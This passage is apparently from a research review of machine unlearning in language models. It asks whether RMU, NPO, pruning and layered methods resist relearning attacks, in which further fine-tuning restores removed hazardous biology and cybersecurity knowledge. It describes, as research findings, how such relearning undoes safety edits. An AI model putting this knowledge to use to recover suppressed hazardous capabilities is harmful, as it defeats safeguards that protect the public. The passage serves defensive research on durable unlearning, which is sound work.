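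A model can seem resistant after further training on retain data alone, yet fail when the forget set is included. On Llama-3.2-3B, training on retain data raised RMU's extraction strength by only 0.068, but adding the forget set to the same data raised it by 0.700.

### The rank correlations

Chen and colleagues compared the two predictors by ranking 30 models on each one and on how much extraction strength rose after training on forget and retain data. The models came from GradDiff, NPO, RMU and the two pruning methods, with three forget sets and two model sizes. A good predictor should have a correlation near −1, because a higher score should go with less relearning. The correlations were −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance. Forget–retain pruning uses the same importance measures as FRAG, so its models are nearly guaranteed a high FRAG score. Without those models, the correlations were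 −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance.

The values that Chen and colleagues list for individual models do not support so large a difference. For the 24 models without forget–retain pruning, the listed distances give the published correlation of −0.10, but the listed FRAG scores give only about −0.30 instead of the published −0.74. Some scores are tied after rounding, but no ordering of the tied models would bring the correlation below about −0.38. The −0.74 may come from scores calculated with other settings, but it is too uncertain to rely on until someone resolves the discrepancy.

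Even the listed correlation comes mostly from the difference between pruning and dense updates. For the 18 models with dense updates, the listed scores give a correlation of about +0.1 for FRAG and +0.4 for distance. Among them, the models that moved further tended to relearn more, probably because a larger forget set increases both the distance and the amount of material the model can relearn.

Comparing GradDiff, NPO and RMU on the same forget set and model size removes that effect. In all six such comparisons, RMU relearned most, whether it had moved least or furthest of the three. NPO moved further than GradDiff and relearned less in all six, as Siddiqui and colleagues' account predicts. Distance may therefore help to compare methods with similar loss functions, but it does not predict that RMU is the least resistant to relearning.

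*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* links its method's larger edits to greater resistance, though a higher learning rate could explain both.

### Pruning and its cost

Forget–retain pruning turns the FRAG idea into an unlearning method. For each row of an MLP matrix, it scores the weights by

rank(F_ij) − β · rank(R_ij) + λ · rank(|W_ij|),

and sets the top 3% to zero. Here β controls how strongly the method avoids weights that matter for retain text, and λ favours large weights so that the edit has an effect.

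Chen and colleagues also tested both predictors on Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows accuracy on the hazardous cybersecurity questions before and after further training on retain data only, and MMLU accuracy before that training.

| Qwen2.5-14B | Distance | FRAG × 100 | Cybersecurity before | After | MMLU before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 58.3 | 58.1 | 78.8 |
| RMU | 26.3 | 0.185 | 47.9 | 55.2 | 78.2 |
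| Noise, standard deviation 0.004 | 403.8 | 0.394 | 56.2 | 53.5 | 74.0 |
| Selective pruning | 464.1 | 3.149 | 51.5 | 51.3 | 76.4 |
| Forget–retain pruning | 443.4 | 9.198 | 42.9 | 41.7 | 66.8 |

RMU had removed 10.4 points of cybersecurity accuracy, and further training restored 7.3 of them. In the model with added noise, accuracy fell further instead of recovering, but this doesn't make the model resistant, because it had lost very little accuracy to begin with. The same applies, less strongly, to selective pruning. Forget–retain pruning removed more accuracy than RMU and none of it returned, but MMLU also fell by 12 points, so part of the cybersecurity loss is probably due to damage to the model as a whole.

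Some of Chen and colleagues' controls address this problem. When they adjusted RMU and their pruning method to have similar utility on TOFU, extraction strength still rose 1.9 to 4.9 times as much after RMU as after pruning. They also compared the two pruning methods at similar distances from the original model (120.1 and 122.8). Extraction strength rose by 0.144 after selective pruning and 0.049 after forget–retain pruning. However, forget–retain pruning also had lower utility (0.366 compared with 0.499), so this second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of weights.

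Pruned models also relearned when the further training continued. After ten passes over forget and retain data, extraction strength was 0.999 for an RMU model, 0.820 for NPO and 0.752 for forget–retain pruning. It was 0.365 for a model retrained without the forget set, which indicates how much a model can learn from the forget text in ten passes. The pruned model's score was about twice that, so either pruning had left much of the material in the other 97% of the MLP weights, or the rest of the network made it easier to learn again.

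### Curvature and the length of the way back

Distance can't determine how long relearning takes, because the same distance can take one step or hundreds. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure the time by adding up, over all steps of further training, how far the forget-set loss remains above its minimum. They prove that, for gradient descent on a convex loss, this total is at most

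(λ₁/λ_d) · (L(θ₁) − L*),

where L(θ₁) is the unlearned model's loss on the forget set, L* is the lowest possible loss, and λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss at the unlearned model. Their ratio, the *condition number*, is large if the loss is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. The formula has no term for distance from the original.

Suppose the loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and training uses a step size of 1. A model displaced by 1 in the steep direction returns in one step. A model displaced by 1 in the flat direction covers 1% of the remaining distance per step and takes 69 steps to get halfway back. But the second model has forgotten much less. Its loss is 0.005 above the minimum, compared with 0.5 for the first, and it would have to move ten times as far to forget as much.

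This could explain why distance and resistance were correlated in the image classifiers. If two models have forgotten equally, the one that moved in flat directions has moved further and takes longer to return. When models have forgotten unequally, as in the language-model tests, the correlation can disappear.

Real networks don't have convex losses, and a higher upper limit doesn't guarantee a longer delay. Tran and Woo nevertheless used the idea to design an unlearning method for image classifiers and image generators. Each step combines gradient ascent on the forget set with training on the retain set, and mixes a little of a new random initialisation into the weights. They report strong resistance to relearning. Like weight distortion, the method gradually erases the original weights while training on the retain set preserves what is still needed.

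*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* examines language models' activations instead of their weights. It reports that existing unlearning methods mostly change the activations' dominant components, and that further training easily reverses these changes. Changes to minor components were more resistant. This would fit the gradient argument, since a component that is usually small contributes little to the gradient. Unlearning that targeted the minor components, without a term that rewards distance, reduced recovery on the hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions.

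### Several suppressing mechanisms instead of one

Resistance can also increase without any removal. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) suggests that ordinary unlearning creates one *inhibitor*, a mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set. Further training on part of the set disables the inhibitor, so the model recovers the rest of the set too.

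Their method is meant to create several inhibitors. It divides the forget set into parts A, B and C. The model first unlearns A while being trained to keep B and C, then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. If the first stage creates an inhibitor for A alone, later training on B or C should leave that inhibitor in place.

Qian and colleagues tested this with RMU on Zephyr-7B and the hazardous-knowledge questions. They trained each model on one part of the question set, using either multiple-choice questions or ordinary text on the subject, and measured its accuracy on the other parts.

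| Trained on | Tested on | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, text | Layered RMU, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 41 | 31 | 48 | 44 |
| C | A | 43 | 26 | 50 | 36 |
| C | B | 39 | 34 | 44 | 42 |
| A | B | 41 | 40 | 45 | 49 |
| A | C | 45 | 50 | 49 | 54 |
| B | C | 46 | 50 | 48 | 54 |

Training on a later part restored less of the earlier ones, as expected. After training on questions from C, accuracy on A was 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Later parts had little or no protection against training on earlier ones, and training on text instead of questions weakened the effect throughout. The layered version of another method, SimNPO, protected more evenly in both directions.

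The one-way protection suggests that A was still suppressed rather than removed, because otherwise it is hard to explain why the order of the stages matters so much. However, the layered method also trains in three stages, which may have moved the weights further. Qian and colleagues don't report distances, so they can't rule out that some of the resistance came from the longer training.

### Models with nothing to relearn

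Low recovery after further training has at least two explanations besides successful unlearning. The model may have forgotten nothing, so there was little to recover, or unlearning may have damaged it so badly that a short run of training can't repair it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) separates these cases by measuring how much unlearning changed a model's internal structure on the forgotten subject and on general text.

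The study trained 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B further and measured how much their accuracy rose on the hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions. Models with almost no structural change recovered almost nothing, because they had little to recover. Models with large changes on general text also recovered little, because their general behaviour had collapsed. The RMU model, which had changed mainly on the unlearned subject, regained 27 percentage points. The model trained with AdapRMU, the variant of RMU that adjusts its scaling factor, regained 30.

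Models that changed more on the forgotten subject also relearned more (rank correlation 0.65). Siddiqui and colleagues found the opposite relationship using weight distance, a different measure of change. Part of the correlation here comes from models that forgot nothing, which had not changed and had nothing to regain. Among the eight models that had not collapsed, the rank correlation was 0.68, but with so few models it could be due to chance (p = 0.062).

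The choice of further training matters as much as the choice of models. In a controlled test on a secret string, *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) found that training on the secret itself brought it back within one to three steps, whichever part of the model the researchers had edited. Training on background text for 50 steps did not bring it back. But a probe could still read the secret from the edited model's activations throughout, so the failure to relearn it from background text did not show that the edit had removed it.

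*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods by retraining the unlearned models on hazardous biology material and testing them on held-out questions. None of the methods prevented relearning once the tests covered enough learning rates. Resistance measured at a single training setting, as in most of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, may therefore show only that the setting was too weak.
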